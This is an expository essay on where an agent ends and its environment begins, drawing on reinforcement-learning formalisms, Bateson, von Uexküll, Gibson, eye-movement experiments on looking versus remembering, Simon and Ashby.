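# Where an agent ends and its environment begins when memory, traces and other agents carry information

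## What does it mean to draw a line between an agent and its environment?

An agent is the part of a system that someone describes as using information to choose actions, and the environment is the rest of the system. Drawing a boundary between them sorts the system's variables into two groups, which determines what counts as the agent's input and output. Philosophers of mind, cognitive scientists and theorists of learning machines all need a boundary before they can develop their accounts, but they draw it in different places: at the skin, well inside the skin, around a person and her notebook, or around the whole crew of a ship. The observer is whoever draws the boundary, and may be a scientist, a designer or the agent itself.

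Much of the disagreement arises because an agent can get the same information from several places, some of which seem closer to the agent than others.

### A walker at a fork

A woman is walking to a hut through a forest she does not know well. At a fork she takes the left-hand path. Four things might explain her choice.

A hiker on her way to a hut reaches a fork in the path, where a signpost has the hut's name on its left arm. The signpost is a cue, something present now that she can perceive and use to guide what she does. She also remembers from a map she studied the evening before that the route keeps left after the stream. This is a stored memory, a state inside the body that past events changed and that affects later behaviour. On an earlier attempt she took the right-hand path, ended up in a bog, came back and chalked a cross on the beech where that path begins. The cross is a trace,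 a lasting change in the world outside the body, left by earlier activity, that can affect later behaviour. Her companion, another agent who has walked here before, tells her to go left.

Someone watching from behind could not tell from the turn alone which of the four caused it. To find out, they would have to interfere by covering the signpost, washing off the chalk or sending the companion home.

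### The loop in symbols

Theorists of learning machines describe this kind of situation as a loop. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, give a very general version. At each time $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and then registers an observation $O_{t+1}$. The sequence so far is the history,

$$H_t = (A_0, O_1, A_1, O_2, \ldots, A_{t-1}, O_t).$$

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. A function $\rho$ describes the environment, where $\rho(o \mid H_t, A_t)$ is the probability that the environment returns observation $o$ given the history $H_t$ and the action $A_t$.

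No walker carries her whole history around with her, and no practical machine does either, since the history grows without end and memory does not. So the agent keeps an internal state $X_t$ and revises it at each step:

$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, O_{t+1}, U_{t+1}),$$

where $U_{t+1}$ stands for any randomness in the agent's own procedure. From then on, the past can influence the agent's choice only through $X_t$ or through whatever the environment sends back. The walker's discovery of the bog is an early item in her history. If she still remembers it at the fork, it reaches her choice through $X_t$. If she has forgotten, the chalk cross can bring it back as an observation.

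These equations take the boundary as given. Dong and colleagues specify an environment by a set of actions, a set of observations and the function $\rho$, and whoever writes down the two sets has already drawn the line. An observer can draw it in different places in the same forest. If the observer counts only the woman as the agent, the chalk cross is part of the environment and her glimpse of it is an input. If the observer treats the woman and her chalk marks as one system, the cross becomes part of $X_t$ and the rain that blurs it becomes an input.

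### Two tools from probability

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Toss a fair coin out of sight and have a friend write down the result. Before looking at the note you are uncertain by one bit, the amount in a choice between two equally likely options. If the friend never makes a mistake, the note removes all of it, and the mutual information between coin and note is one bit (about 0.69 nats, if one uses natural logarithms). If the friend writes down the wrong side one time in ten, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits. A note about some other coin carries none. In general,

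$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The measure is symmetrical, so the note carries as much information about the coin as the coin does about the note. The measure does not show whether either one caused the other.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. For example, suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. You draw a coin at random and toss it twice. A head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%, because it makes it more likely that you drew the heads-heavy coin. If you already know you have that coin, the chance of a head on the second toss is 90% whatever happened on the first. The two tosses share about a third of a bit of information when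 you don't know which coin you have, and none when you do.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a textbook on machines that learn from reward, uses conditional independence to describe what makes a good description of a situation. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a state has the Markov property if, given that state and the action taken, earlier states and actions make no difference to the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose an observer of the forest records only which fork the walker has reached. This record lacks the property, because whether she is about to see a cross on the beech depends on whether she has been there before. If the observer also records whether the cross is there, knowing about the walker's earlier visit no longer helps predict whether she will see it.

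### Four criteria for the line

The simplest criterion is location. The agent ends at its skin, or at its casing if it is a machine. Anyone can check where that boundary is, and it does not move when the task changes. For some purposes it is clearly the right choice. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) grants that an ecologist who budgets energy in a coral reef or a redwood forest is right to use the cell membrane or the skin as the boundary of her units, because she can measure what crosses them. He thinks the skin is the wrong boundary when the subject is information. But in *Form, Substance, and Difference*, a lecture reprinted in the book, Bateson (1970) allows that signals do travel differently inside and outside the skin. Living tissue passes a signal on with its own metabolic energy, while light and sound outside mostly get their energy from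 the source, though he notes exceptions on both sides.

The criteria of function and statistical separation are harder to apply just by looking. Something belongs to the agent by function if it does the job that a part of the agent would otherwise do. The statistical boundary lies wherever the inside is independent of the outside given some set of variables.

Sutton and Barto draw the line by control, counting whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. So does the reward, the number that the agent tries to maximise, even though a body presumably computes it internally. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The boundary is the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not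 of its knowledge". A Rubik's cube is therefore part of the environment even for a person who knows exactly how it works, and that person may still fail to solve it.

Location and control sort the walker's four sources differently.

| Source | Inside her skin? | Can she change it at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | No | No |
| Remembered route | Yes | No |
| Chalk marks | No | Yes, within reach of her arm |
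| Companion | No | No, she can only ask |

The two criteria give the same result for the signpost and the companion, but opposite results for the memory and the chalk. The mark on the tree passes a test that the memory in her head fails, because she can rub out the cross and draw an arrow whenever she likes, but she cannot decide to forget the bog. Trying hard to forget it is more likely to fix it in her mind.

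Sutton and Barto's rule does not make the chalk part of the walker. It puts whatever she cannot change arbitrarily outside her, but it does not put everything she can change arbitrarily inside. On a strict reading, she doesn't control the chalk absolutely either, because she needs dry bark, a stick of chalk and a working arm, and the same rule already counts her arm as environment. Read that strictly, the rule leaves almost nothing inside her except the choosing. This is good enough for Sutton and Barto, who want to state learning problems cleanly, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know which of the walker's resources are parts of her.

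Which side of the line memory falls on depends on that purpose. The walker turns left in both of the following formalisms, but they place memory differently. In Sutton and Barto's loop, the agent receives a state at each step and bases its choice on it. That state can include memory of past sensations, in which case memory reaches the agent as an input. In the loop of Dong and colleagues, the agent maintains its own internal state, so memory is on the agent's side.

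The rule also does not pick out a single boundary for each body, because what an agent can change arbitrarily depends on what counts as its actions. Sutton and Barto acknowledge this. In one of their exercises, the actions involved in driving could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these levels or whether the choice is free, and leave the question to the reader. Their own text suggests that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes. In a complicated robot, for example, a high-level agent's decisions may be part of the situation that a lower-level agent faces.

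In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) use a looser version of control, which gives a different boundary again. They note that an agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state, so the forest can change all of them, as when the woman twists her ankle on a root. They first define the self by reliable control, then relax that criterion. Because a vulnerable agent controls even itself imperfectly, it may come to include in its model of itself whatever it can predict and coordinate with, including other agents. On this account, a companion who has walked with the woman for years might fall partly inside her boundary, though he would not have on their first outing. They argue for this from general conditions of life in a physical world and sketch a framework for studying it in learning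 agents, so their work shows how an agent's boundary could move but not that any agent's boundary does.

### The blind man's stick

Bateson worried instead that drawing any line across a working circuit would spoil the explanation. His example is a blind man tapping his way along a street with a stick. Bateson calls it nonsense to ask whether the man begins at the handle, halfway down the stick, or at the tip. The stick is a pathway for differences, such as the one between kerb and road, and Bateson defines a unit of information as a difference that makes a difference. A line drawn anywhere across the stick cuts the circuit that determines where the man puts his foot next.

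He advises drawing the boundary so that it doesn't cut any pathway needed to explain the behaviour in question. Explaining the man's walking requires the whole loop of street, stick and man, but explaining how he eats when he sits down to lunch doesn't require the stick. Relevant memories also belong inside the boundary. At the fork, the rule includes whichever of the four sources the walker actually used, so the signpost is left out if she never glanced at it, even though it stands two metres from her.

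Bateson also holds that no part of a self-correcting circuit has unilateral control over the rest. The governor of a steam engine adjusts the fuel, but the engine's speed moves the governor, and that speed depends in turn on what the governor did a moment earlier. This claim seems compatible with Sutton and Barto's rule, even though that rule defines the boundary by absolute control, because the rule concerns a single step and Bateson's claim concerns the whole circuit over time. At time $t$ only the agent selects $A_t$, which is all the rule needs. But the policy selects $A_t$ based on $H_t$, which includes the agent's earlier actions and what came back from them.

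Bateson's method identifies a unit of explanation, but an explanation can always be extended. Someone painted the signpost, for example, and the painter had a map. The observer has to decide which pathways are relevant, and Bateson acknowledges this by making the limits of an individual mind depend on what one wants to explain. The resulting unit includes the street, so it is not an agent in the ordinary sense of a part that chooses. Bateson admitted that he could not live by the idea himself, and that when he cut down a tree, he still thought "I" was cutting it down.

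### Four views of cognition

Later philosophers and cognitive scientists developed competing positions from the example of the stick. Newen and Gallagher (2026) define three of the four positions that matter most for the boundary in *4E Cognition*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

- Embodied cognition is the view that the body's form and movement do part of the work of thinking.
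- Embedded cognition is the view that thinking depends heavily on outside resources but takes place within the organism.
- Extended cognition is the view that some outside resources are literally parts of a thinking process.
- Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as the work of a whole group of people and tools. The usual example is the navigation of a large naval vessel, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* recounts from the work of Edwin Hutchins, is too much for any one person and falls to several specialists, each with a task.

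Embedded and extended cognition are easy to confuse, since both give the outside world a large role. Newen and Gallagher use a car to explain the difference. The motor is constitutive, because without one it would not be a car. Fuel is only causally relevant, because a car with an empty tank is still a car. They then apply the different views to the white cane. Defenders of embodied cognition point out that a person whose arm became shorter would have to relearn how to use the cane. Defenders of extended cognition count the cane as part of the ability to navigate, since the ability essentially depends on it. Embedded cognition covers the raised floor markings in many stations, which support the use of the cane.

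The comparison with the car is clear because everyone agrees on what a car is. People don't agree on what thinking is, so two people can accept every fact about how the walker uses her chalk and still disagree about whether the chalk is part of her thinking, as a motor is part of a car, or only something her thinking depends on, like fuel. Newen and Gallagher say that the two views differ only minimally for cognitive science, but that the difference matters for philosophical reasoning.

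### Mechanism, explanation and responsibility

People who ask where an agent ends may be asking where the parts of a mechanism lie, what explains the behaviour, or who is responsible for it. Suppose a walker who marks her route with chalk follows a signpost into a bog because a prankster turned it in the night. The mechanism that chose the path includes her eyes and brain, and a defender of extended cognition might add her chalk marks. An explanation of her wrong turn has to include the prankster, whom nobody would call part of her. Most people would hold the prankster responsible, though some would partly blame her if a companion had warned her that the sign was wrong.

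An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Bateson leaves the blind man's stick out of the system when the man sits down to lunch, because the aim is then to explain his eating rather than his walking. That change alone does not show whether the stick was part of the man while he walked. The axe is part of the circuit that fells a tree, but if the tree belonged to a neighbour, the man who swung the axe is liable for the damage.

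## Does a perceptual cue belong to the perceiver or to the world?

Of the four things that might turn the walker left at the fork, the signpost seems the easiest to classify as agent or environment, because it stands outside her skin and she can't change it at will. But a cue is something that an agent can perceive and use, and the signpost is a cue to the hut only for some agents. A hiker who reads the language learns from it which path to take. A hiker who doesn't can tell only that somebody thought the fork worth marking, and a deer learns nothing about the hut. The wood and paint are the same in all three cases, so whether the post is a cue must depend partly on the perceiver.

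Two classic accounts differ on how much of a perceptual cue belongs to the perceiver. In one, the animal makes its own cues, while in the other, the information is already in the light before any animal picks it up.

### The tick and her few signs

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll distinguishes an animal's surroundings, which are whatever a human observer sees around it, from its *Umwelt*, the part of those surroundings that the animal itself can perceive and act on. Translators often render *Umwelt* as "environment", but most writers on agents use that word for everything outside the agent, so the German term is less ambiguous. In an older translation of the book, *A Stroll through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, he asks the reader to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, filled only with what that creature perceives.

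His best-known case is the tick. After mating, the eyeless female uses her light-sensitive skin to find her way to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. A cold landing means she has missed, and she climbs back up. Experimenters found that a tick will drink any fluid at the right temperature through an artificial membrane, so she appears to have no sense of taste. Her Umwelt therefore contains only light on the skin, one smell, warmth, and the difference between hair and bare skin.

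Von Uexküll also explains how a cue forms. On his account, each receptor cell contributes its own sign, and the signs of many cells combine into a unit. The cue seems to be out in the world because the animal places this unit outside itself, as a property of some object. For example, the sensation of blue becomes the blueness of the sky.

Von Uexküll cites an experiment by Ernst Heinrich Weber as evidence. If you set the two points of a compass a little over a centimetre apart on the nape of someone's neck, the person feels two points. If you then slide them down the back without changing the gap, they seem to move closer together until they feel like one. Von Uexküll concludes that the places an animal perceives are something it adds to the things around it. The experiment shows that the fineness of perceived space depends on the skin, but it can't show that space is only in the perceiver,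 because it works only if the gap between the points really stays the same.

So the hut's name on the signpost is a cue in the walker's Umwelt because she has eyes and has learned to read. A tick could climb the same post and find only a perch. Even "the same post" is a human description, since von Uexküll says the surroundings in which an observer places an animal are the observer's own Umwelt.

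That last step is the weak point, because von Uexküll denies that a single space holds for all living beings, but his account of the tick relies on a world beyond both hers and his own. When a tick smells a real mammal but drops onto a cold stone, the mammal's position explains why she missed, and the few signs she can detect do not. The experiments with artificial membranes also make sense only if there is a fact about what lay behind the membrane, whatever the tick could detect. Scientists shut in their own bubbles could report that their bubbles differ from the tick's, but they couldn't say that she had made a mistake.

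A milder version avoids this. Stapleton (2022), in *Enacting Environments*, holds that a person and a butterfly share a world but have different environments. Stapleton defends the enactive approach, on which an organism's own activity determines which parts of the world matter to it. The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium must keep rebuilding itself or fall apart, and sugar has value for it because it can use sugar to rebuild. The chemistry of sugar is the same for everyone, and only its status as food depends on the cell. This version keeps the most plausible part of von Uexküll's view and drops his claim about space.

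### Gibson's structured light

The psychologist James Gibson started instead from the world. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that the light around an animal has a structure specific to the surfaces it came from. Light reflected from the trees, the path and the signpost reaches the fork from every direction, in a pattern that depends on how those surfaces are arranged. The pattern is there whether or not anyone is standing at the fork. When someone walks through it, the pattern changes in regular ways, while some relations within it stay constant. According to McGann's *Convergently Emergent* (2020), later ecological psychologists think this wealth of detail lets an animal act without complex inference, so that learning to perceive is mostly learning to make finer discriminations.

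A little geometry shows what such information can look like. Suppose the sign has width $w$ and the walker approaches it at a steady speed $v$ from a distance $d$. When it is not too close, it fills an angle of about $\theta = w/d$ in her view, and the angle grows at the rate $\dot\theta = wv/d^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{d}{v},$$

which is the time until she reaches it. A sign half a metre wide and ten metres ahead fills 0.05 radians. If she walks at one metre per second, that angle grows by 0.005 radians per second, and the ratio is ten seconds. She doesn't need to know the sign's size, its distance or her own speed, because the changing light is enough. Stapleton mentions a similar shortcut in dogs, which catch a ball by adjusting their running speed so that it seems to fall at a constant rate.

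Gibson used the term "affordance" for what the surroundings offer a particular animal, for good or ill. A fallen trunk at knee height affords sitting to the woman, but it blocks a toddler's way and may shelter a beetle. Whether the trunk affords sitting depends on its height and rigidity and on the length of her legs, so the affordance is a fact about the two together. It doesn't depend on her noticing it, since the trunk would hold her weight even if she walked past without looking.

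At the fork, Gibson would place the information in the light, but he would say that whether a path is walkable depends on the walker's body. McGann reports that Varela and colleagues, in the 1991 book that introduced the enactive approach, accused Gibson of trying to build the relation between animal and environment from the environment's side alone. Ecological psychologists have since made the opposite complaint, that enactivists have the agent bring forth a world from surroundings that have no structure of their own.

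Stoffregen and Bardy, whose argument McGann accepts, criticise Gibson from within his own tradition. They say that no perceiver deals with purely optical structure, because seeing always also involves the senses of balance and movement. If the sign grows larger in the walker's view, she may be walking towards it or someone may be carrying it towards her, and what she feels in her legs helps her tell which. The useful pattern spans several kinds of energy, and the perceiver needs a body to combine them.

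The signpost poses a more serious difficulty, because the light specifies the shape of the letters and the direction of the arm but not where the hut is. That depends on a convention and on the honesty of whoever put up the sign. If pranksters had turned the signposts at half the forks in the forest, chosen at random, the direction of an arm would carry no information about the direction of the hut, even though the light from each sign would have the same structure as when the sign is right. A correct sign is also no use to a walker who can't read it. Gibson's theory works best for trunks, slopes and approaching objects, where physical laws link the light to the thing perceived.

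Baggs and Chemero, whom McGann also discusses, find that Gibson uses "environment" in two senses. Sometimes he means what is available to any animal of a certain kind, which they call a habitat, and sometimes what is available to one individual with its own history of learning, which they call an Umwelt, after von Uexküll. The signpost is in every hiker's habitat, but it is a cue to the hut only in the Umwelt of those who can read it.

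Putting the disagreement this way narrows it. The paint and the patterned light would exist without the walker, and she would be able to read without this signpost, but the cue depends on both. Calling it "hers" or "the world's" is therefore incomplete. An observer who places the cue on one side of a boundary has to say which stage of the process "cue" refers to.

### Following one signal inward

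Sunlight falls on the sign, and the dark letters reflect less of it than the pale wood. The patterned light enters the walker's eye and changes the chemistry of receptor cells in her retina. Impulses travel along the optic nerve. In her brain, some nerve cells respond to edges and others to more complicated shapes, and at some point she recognises the name of the hut. This leads her to decide to go left, and she walks that way.

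An observer can draw the boundary at any of these stages and call whatever crosses it the input.

| Where the observer draws the line | Input | What joins the forest in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| At the surface of the eye | Patterned light | Nothing |
| Behind the retina | Impulses in the optic nerve | Most of the eye |
| After recognition | The hut's name, on the left arm | The eye and much of the visual brain |
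| At the choice itself | A reason to go left | Nearly all of her |

Where the boundary is drawn also affects which inputs count as the same. In *A Stroll through the Worlds*, von Uexküll cites the physiologist Johannes Müller, who showed that light, pressure and electric current all produce a sensation of light when they affect the optic nerve. A flash and a poke are therefore different inputs if the boundary is at the surface of the eye, but they can be the same input if it is behind the retina.

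Von Uexküll uses Müller's result in an imagined argument between a physiologist and a biologist. The physiologist traces a reflex in the tick from a receptor, which admits only certain influences, to the muscle that moves a leg, and finds a chain of physical causes with nobody operating it. The biologist replies that every cell is an operator, because each responds to whatever strikes it in its own specific way. They agree on every link in the chain but disagree about where in it to find a subject, so tracing the signal more closely wouldn't settle the argument.

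The chain leaves out the walker's own eye and head movements, which change the light that reaches her. Stapleton notes that even a person standing very still makes many tiny eye movements every second and needs them to see. The philosopher Susan Hurley used the name "Classical Sandwich" for the picture in which perception comes first, thinking in the middle and action last. Stapleton thinks the connections among the three are more tangled, like a bowl of spaghetti.

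Randall Beer's dynamical account of agents and environments, published in 1995, suits this better. Beer describes each side by a set of variables that change continuously, and lets each side influence how the other changes. In outline,

$$\dot{x}_A = A\big(x_A, S(x_E)\big), \qquad \dot{x}_E = E\big(x_E, M(x_A)\big).$$

Here $x_A$ is the agent's state and $x_E$ is the environment's state. The function $S$ covers all the ways the environment affects the agent, and $M$ covers all the ways the agent affects the environment. Both equations apply at all times, so no moment counts as the start of the process.

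The equations don't fix where the agent ends, and Beer allows the body to go on either side of the boundary. Take the angle of the walker's knee. If the agent is the whole woman, the angle belongs to $x_A$, and $S$ covers the light on her eyes and the ground under her boots. If the agent is her nervous system, the angle belongs to $x_E$ along with the path and the trees, and $S$ covers the nerve signals from the knee. Moving the boundary relabels the variables but doesn't change how she walks. Sutton and Barto also put muscles and sense organs in the environment, but they draw the boundary according to what the agent controls, while Beer needs only a convenient way to divide a coupled system. Whether the processing in her eye belongs to the agent or the environment therefore depends partly on the observer.

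### Looking again instead of remembering

If perception is a loop, the walker doesn't have to take in everything about the sign at once. She can glance at it, check her footing and look up again. Kevin O'Regan proposed in 1992 that people use the visible world as an outside memory in this way. He argued that they don't need to keep a detailed picture of a scene in their heads, because they can get any detail by moving their eyes.

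To test how far people rely on looking instead of remembering, experimenters need a task in which either would work. In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) had people copy a pattern of coloured blocks however they chose. The copiers kept their use of short-term memory low, below its capacity, and put off gathering each piece of information by making more eye movements.

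Jeff Pelz, one of the three, repeated the experiment with real blocks in his 1995 thesis, *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, so that people could move naturally. Each person sat before a board with three areas. One held the model, a pattern of eight blocks in four colours. Another held loose blocks, and the person built the copy in the third. People had to copy the pattern with one hand, as quickly as possible without mistakes. A head-mounted camera tracked where they were looking.

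On average, people looked at the model 1.51 times for every block they copied. (The thesis describes ten participants in its method but gives averages for 14.) The most common sequence was to look at the model, pick up a block, look at the model again and put the block down. Pelz thinks people noted the block's colour on the first look and its position on the second. They could have managed with fewer looks, because in an earlier computer version of the task, people could copy up to four blocks from memory with few errors.

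Two further experiments count against the idea that the extra looks take no added time or effort because eyes are faster than hands and are free while the hand is moving. When all the blocks were the same colour, so that only position mattered, four people's average fell from 1.6 looks per block to 1.0, as one would expect if they had been looking separately for colour. In the other experiment, Pelz moved the three areas far apart, so that looking back meant turning the head and trunk and took an average of about 0.42 seconds per look. Nine people's average fell from 1.43 looks per block to 1.17, or from about eleven looks per pattern to about nine. Nobody stopped looking back, and the person who looked least in the spread-out layout still averaged 6.4 looks for eight blocks.

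People also evidently remembered more of the pattern as they went along, even though nobody had set out to memorise it. They looked at the model at least twice for over 90% of first blocks, but for only 30% of eighth blocks.

Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre used virtual reality to increase the effort of looking in smaller steps. In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* (2021), 24 people wore headsets with built-in eye trackers and copied arrangements of eight unfamiliar objects. The model stood at 0°, 45°, 90° or 135° from the place where people built the copy, so at the largest angle they had to turn well away from the copy to see the model. Each person copied 28 arrangements at each angle, and the analysis covers 2,664 arrangements in all.

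Working memory briefly stores what a person is using at the moment. Draschkow and colleagues measured its use by counting the features a person remembered between looks at the model. Each object has two features, its identity and its location. If someone looked at the model, picked up the right object and looked back before placing it, that counted as one feature. Placing the object before looking back counted as two, and picking up the next object as well counted as three.

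With the model at 0°, people used only one feature at a time in 60% of cases. At 135°, this fell below 30%, and they used two features in close to half of cases. They used four features in about 1% of cases at 0° and 10% at 135°. The average rose linearly with the angle, from about one feature to about two. This is a modest rise, given that laboratory tests usually put working memory capacity at around four items.

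People also weren't simply choosing the fastest method, since at every angle they finished sooner when they relied more on memory. The benefit levelled off at two or three features, and holding more in mind meant looking at the model for longer beforehand. People seem to have found remembering unpleasant or risky enough to give up some speed to avoid it, even though the experimenters had asked them to be quick.

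These counts come from gaze, which is an imperfect guide to memory. Someone who looks back may have forgotten the location, or may remember it well and want to be sure. The counts therefore measure how much people used from memory before checking, which could be less than they knew. But people looked longer before high-memory sequences, which suggests that they were memorizing more and not just trusting their memory more. Changing the angle also changed both effort and time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

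Other research suggests that the effort of looking is only one of several influences on the balance between remembering and exploring. Kibbe and Kowler (2011), in *Visual search for category sets*, found that this balance also depended on how hard the items were to perceive and how demanding the thinking was. Luo and Franchak (2022) add time pressure, the consequences of errors and previous training.

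### What a substitute proves

The experiments give good evidence that looking and remembering can substitute for each other. When looking takes more effort, people remember more, and when there is less to find out, they look less. Pelz goes further, writing that in a sense eye movements and working memory have "the same logical status" as ways of supplying the values a task requires. The copier needs to know that the next block is red, and can reach for it in the same way whether that information comes from a glance or from memory.

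The model pattern meets the criterion of function, because it does a job that the copier's memory would otherwise do, but that doesn't make it part of her mind. People often switch between an inside source and an outside one without the outside one becoming part of them. A family may stop baking when a bakery opens next door and start again when it moves across town. The bakery's bread does the same job at breakfast as homemade bread, but nobody would count the bakery as part of the kitchen. A defender of extended cognition may have other reasons to count the pattern as part of the copier's thinking. The number of looks per block doesn't help to settle the question, because a defender of embedded cognition, who keeps thinking inside the organism, would predict the same number.

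Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) went further than the 1995 article on block copying. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, they argued that turning the eyes and body towards things plays a crucial role in cognition at time scales of about a third of a second. "Deictic" means pointing, and the idea is that a look works like a pointing finger, so the brain can deal with "the block I am looking at" without storing a description of it.

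Even this doesn't settle where the thinker ends. Bogacz (1997), in *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?*, replied that a disembodied Cartesian brain could use the same strategy if it had some way to direct a sensor and receive the result. Bogacz also suspected that people looked so often because the task was unfamiliar. Pelz's finding that looks became rarer from the first block to the last partly supports this, but people getting to know each new pattern would explain it equally well. Epelboim (1997), in *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world*, doubted that the results extend to thinking in general, because the tasks leave out meaning, purpose and learning. That seems fair, since people have less reason to care about a pattern of coloured blocks than a walker has to care about a signpost that affects where she will sleep.

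A different experiment could at least find out whether a person is relying on the model or on memory at a given moment. Pelz suggested changing all the blocks in the model that the person has not yet copied, between one move and the next. Someone who kept looking at the model would copy the new pattern, while someone working from memory would reproduce the old one. The results would differ because other people can rearrange the model without touching the copier, but they can't change her memory that way. This difference is real, but it places the boundary between the model and her memory only if we already assume that her memory is part of her.

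## Is a stored memory part of the agent?

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, proposed treating a person's memory as part of the environment, though most people assume that what they remember is part of them. He wanted to show that the part of us that thinks is simple but looks complicated because of what it has to work with.

### The ant on the beach

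Simon starts with an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It climbs a steep dune at an angle and goes round a pebble. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon attributes this complexity to the surface of the beach. The ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it reaches it. Another small creature heading for the same place might well take a similar path. So might a machine of the same size with a few rules for slopes and obstacles, even though its parts would be nothing like an ant's cells.

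Simon hypothesises that human beings are also quite simple as behaving systems, and that most of the apparent complexity of their behaviour reflects their surroundings. Someone who has studied law for thirty years is an obvious difficulty for this view, since much of what makes her behaviour complicated is in her head. Simon qualifies the hypothesis by restricting it to thinking and by treating the large store of information that a stimulus can call up "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment".

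He keeps one part of memory, a small and fast short-term store, inside with the processor. Its limits are among the few fixed facts about human thinking that he recognises. He estimates that it holds about seven items and that moving one item into long-term memory may take five to ten seconds.

In one of Simon's examples, each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. A solver who works from right to left, and abandons an assignment as soon as it leads to a contradiction, examines only 68 branches. A better solver notices that in the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9. Since D + D makes T equal to 0, E must be 9. Similar reasoning about the other columns leaves almost nothing to trial and error. Simon points out that once someone has chosen a strategy,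 the course of the search depends only on the structure of the problem. Watching the solver therefore reveals the strategy and perhaps some limits of memory and speed, but very little about the nervous system.

Simon finds the same limits in experiments where people have to discover a concept, such as "yellow", from cards that vary in colour, shape and size. Each card rules out about half of the remaining simple concepts, so an efficient guesser needs only about one more card when the number of features doubles. People with about four seconds per card and no paper need far more cards than an efficient guesser. Simon thinks anyone of normal intelligence could learn the efficient method with a minute per card and a pencil, so he attributes the difference to the small capacity of short-term memory. As far as he knew, nobody had tested whether trained people could use the method at four seconds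 per card, but he was fairly certain they couldn't.

These examples show why he counts long-term memory as part of the environment. Strategies and facts are learned, and people can replace them with better ones. A solver who knows what O + E = O implies and one who doesn't may have identical processors. If their memories count as environment, the solvers differ in their surroundings, like two ants on different beaches, and a psychologist can look for what the solvers share.

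### How memory differs from a beach

The hypothesis risks being true by definition, because if everything complicated about a person counts as environment, whatever is left will be simple. Simon avoids this by making the falsifiable claim that the same few limits appear in tasks as different as chess, proving theorems and learning lists by rote. But a simple processor with a large memory would have the same limits even if both were inside the person, so the evidence supports the processor's simplicity without showing whether memory is part of the person or the environment.

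Memory also forms differently from a beach. Wind and waves shaped the sand without regard to the ant, while a person's memories depend on where she went, what she paid attention to and what she wanted at the time. The solver's knowledge of columns that add up oddly may come from puzzles she chose to do. Simon's comparison was persuasive partly because we can put a second creature on the same beach and expect a similar path, but we can't give a second walker the first one's memory of a forest. If she tells him about the bog, he will only remember being told about it.

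An ant meets a pebble because it is the next thing on its route, whereas a person remembers something when a stimulus evokes it. Which stimuli evoke it depends on what else she has learned. She can't survey all her memories, and nobody else has direct access to them. They also go wherever she goes.

These differences are good reasons to call the memory hers, but they barely weaken Simon's project. He wanted to find out what is fixed in human thinking, so it made sense for him to group memories with the things that vary from person to person, whereas a doctor treating someone who has lost her memory would group them with the patient.

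### Ashby's two observers

Four decades earlier, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby had raised a more basic doubt. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), his book on the study of control and communication in animals and machines, he argued that whether a system has memory at all depends partly on who is observing it.

He imagines a box with two interacting parts, A and Z, which both receive an input I. Part A also receives input from Z. The box sometimes shows a behaviour B, and this happens whenever Z is in a state called y while the input is at α. Z is in state y exactly when the input one step earlier was μ. A short run of such a box might go like this:

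| Step | Input I | State of Z | Does B appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | μ | not y | No |
| 2 | α | y | Yes |
| 3 | α | not y | No |
| 4 | β | not y | No |
| 5 | α | not y | No |
| 6 | μ | not y | No |
| 7 | α | y | Yes |

Observer One can see the whole table. She predicts B from the current input and state, since B appears whenever the input is α and Z is in state y. Observer Two can see the input and A but not Z. The box seems erratic to him, because the input is α at steps 2, 3, 5 and 7 but B appears at only two of them. Then he checks earlier inputs and finds that B appears whenever μ is followed by α. He can now predict B as well as she can, but only by referring to the past.

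Ashby's two observers, One and Two, might disagree about whether the box has a memory. One would say it has none, because its present state explains everything it does. Two would say it must have one. Ashby doesn't take sides, because One is talking about a system made up of I, A and Z, and Two about one made up of only I and A. Two brings in memory as a substitute for Z, which he can't see.

The same substitution works for events much further back, provided that each leaves a lasting effect. To show how much of the past an observer may need, Ashby asks the reader to prove that predicting a system with $n$ degrees of freedom generally requires at least $n$ observations of the form "at this time, this variable had this value". A swinging pendulum has two, its position and its speed. An observer who can see both needs them at only one moment, but an observer who can see only the position needs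 it at two.

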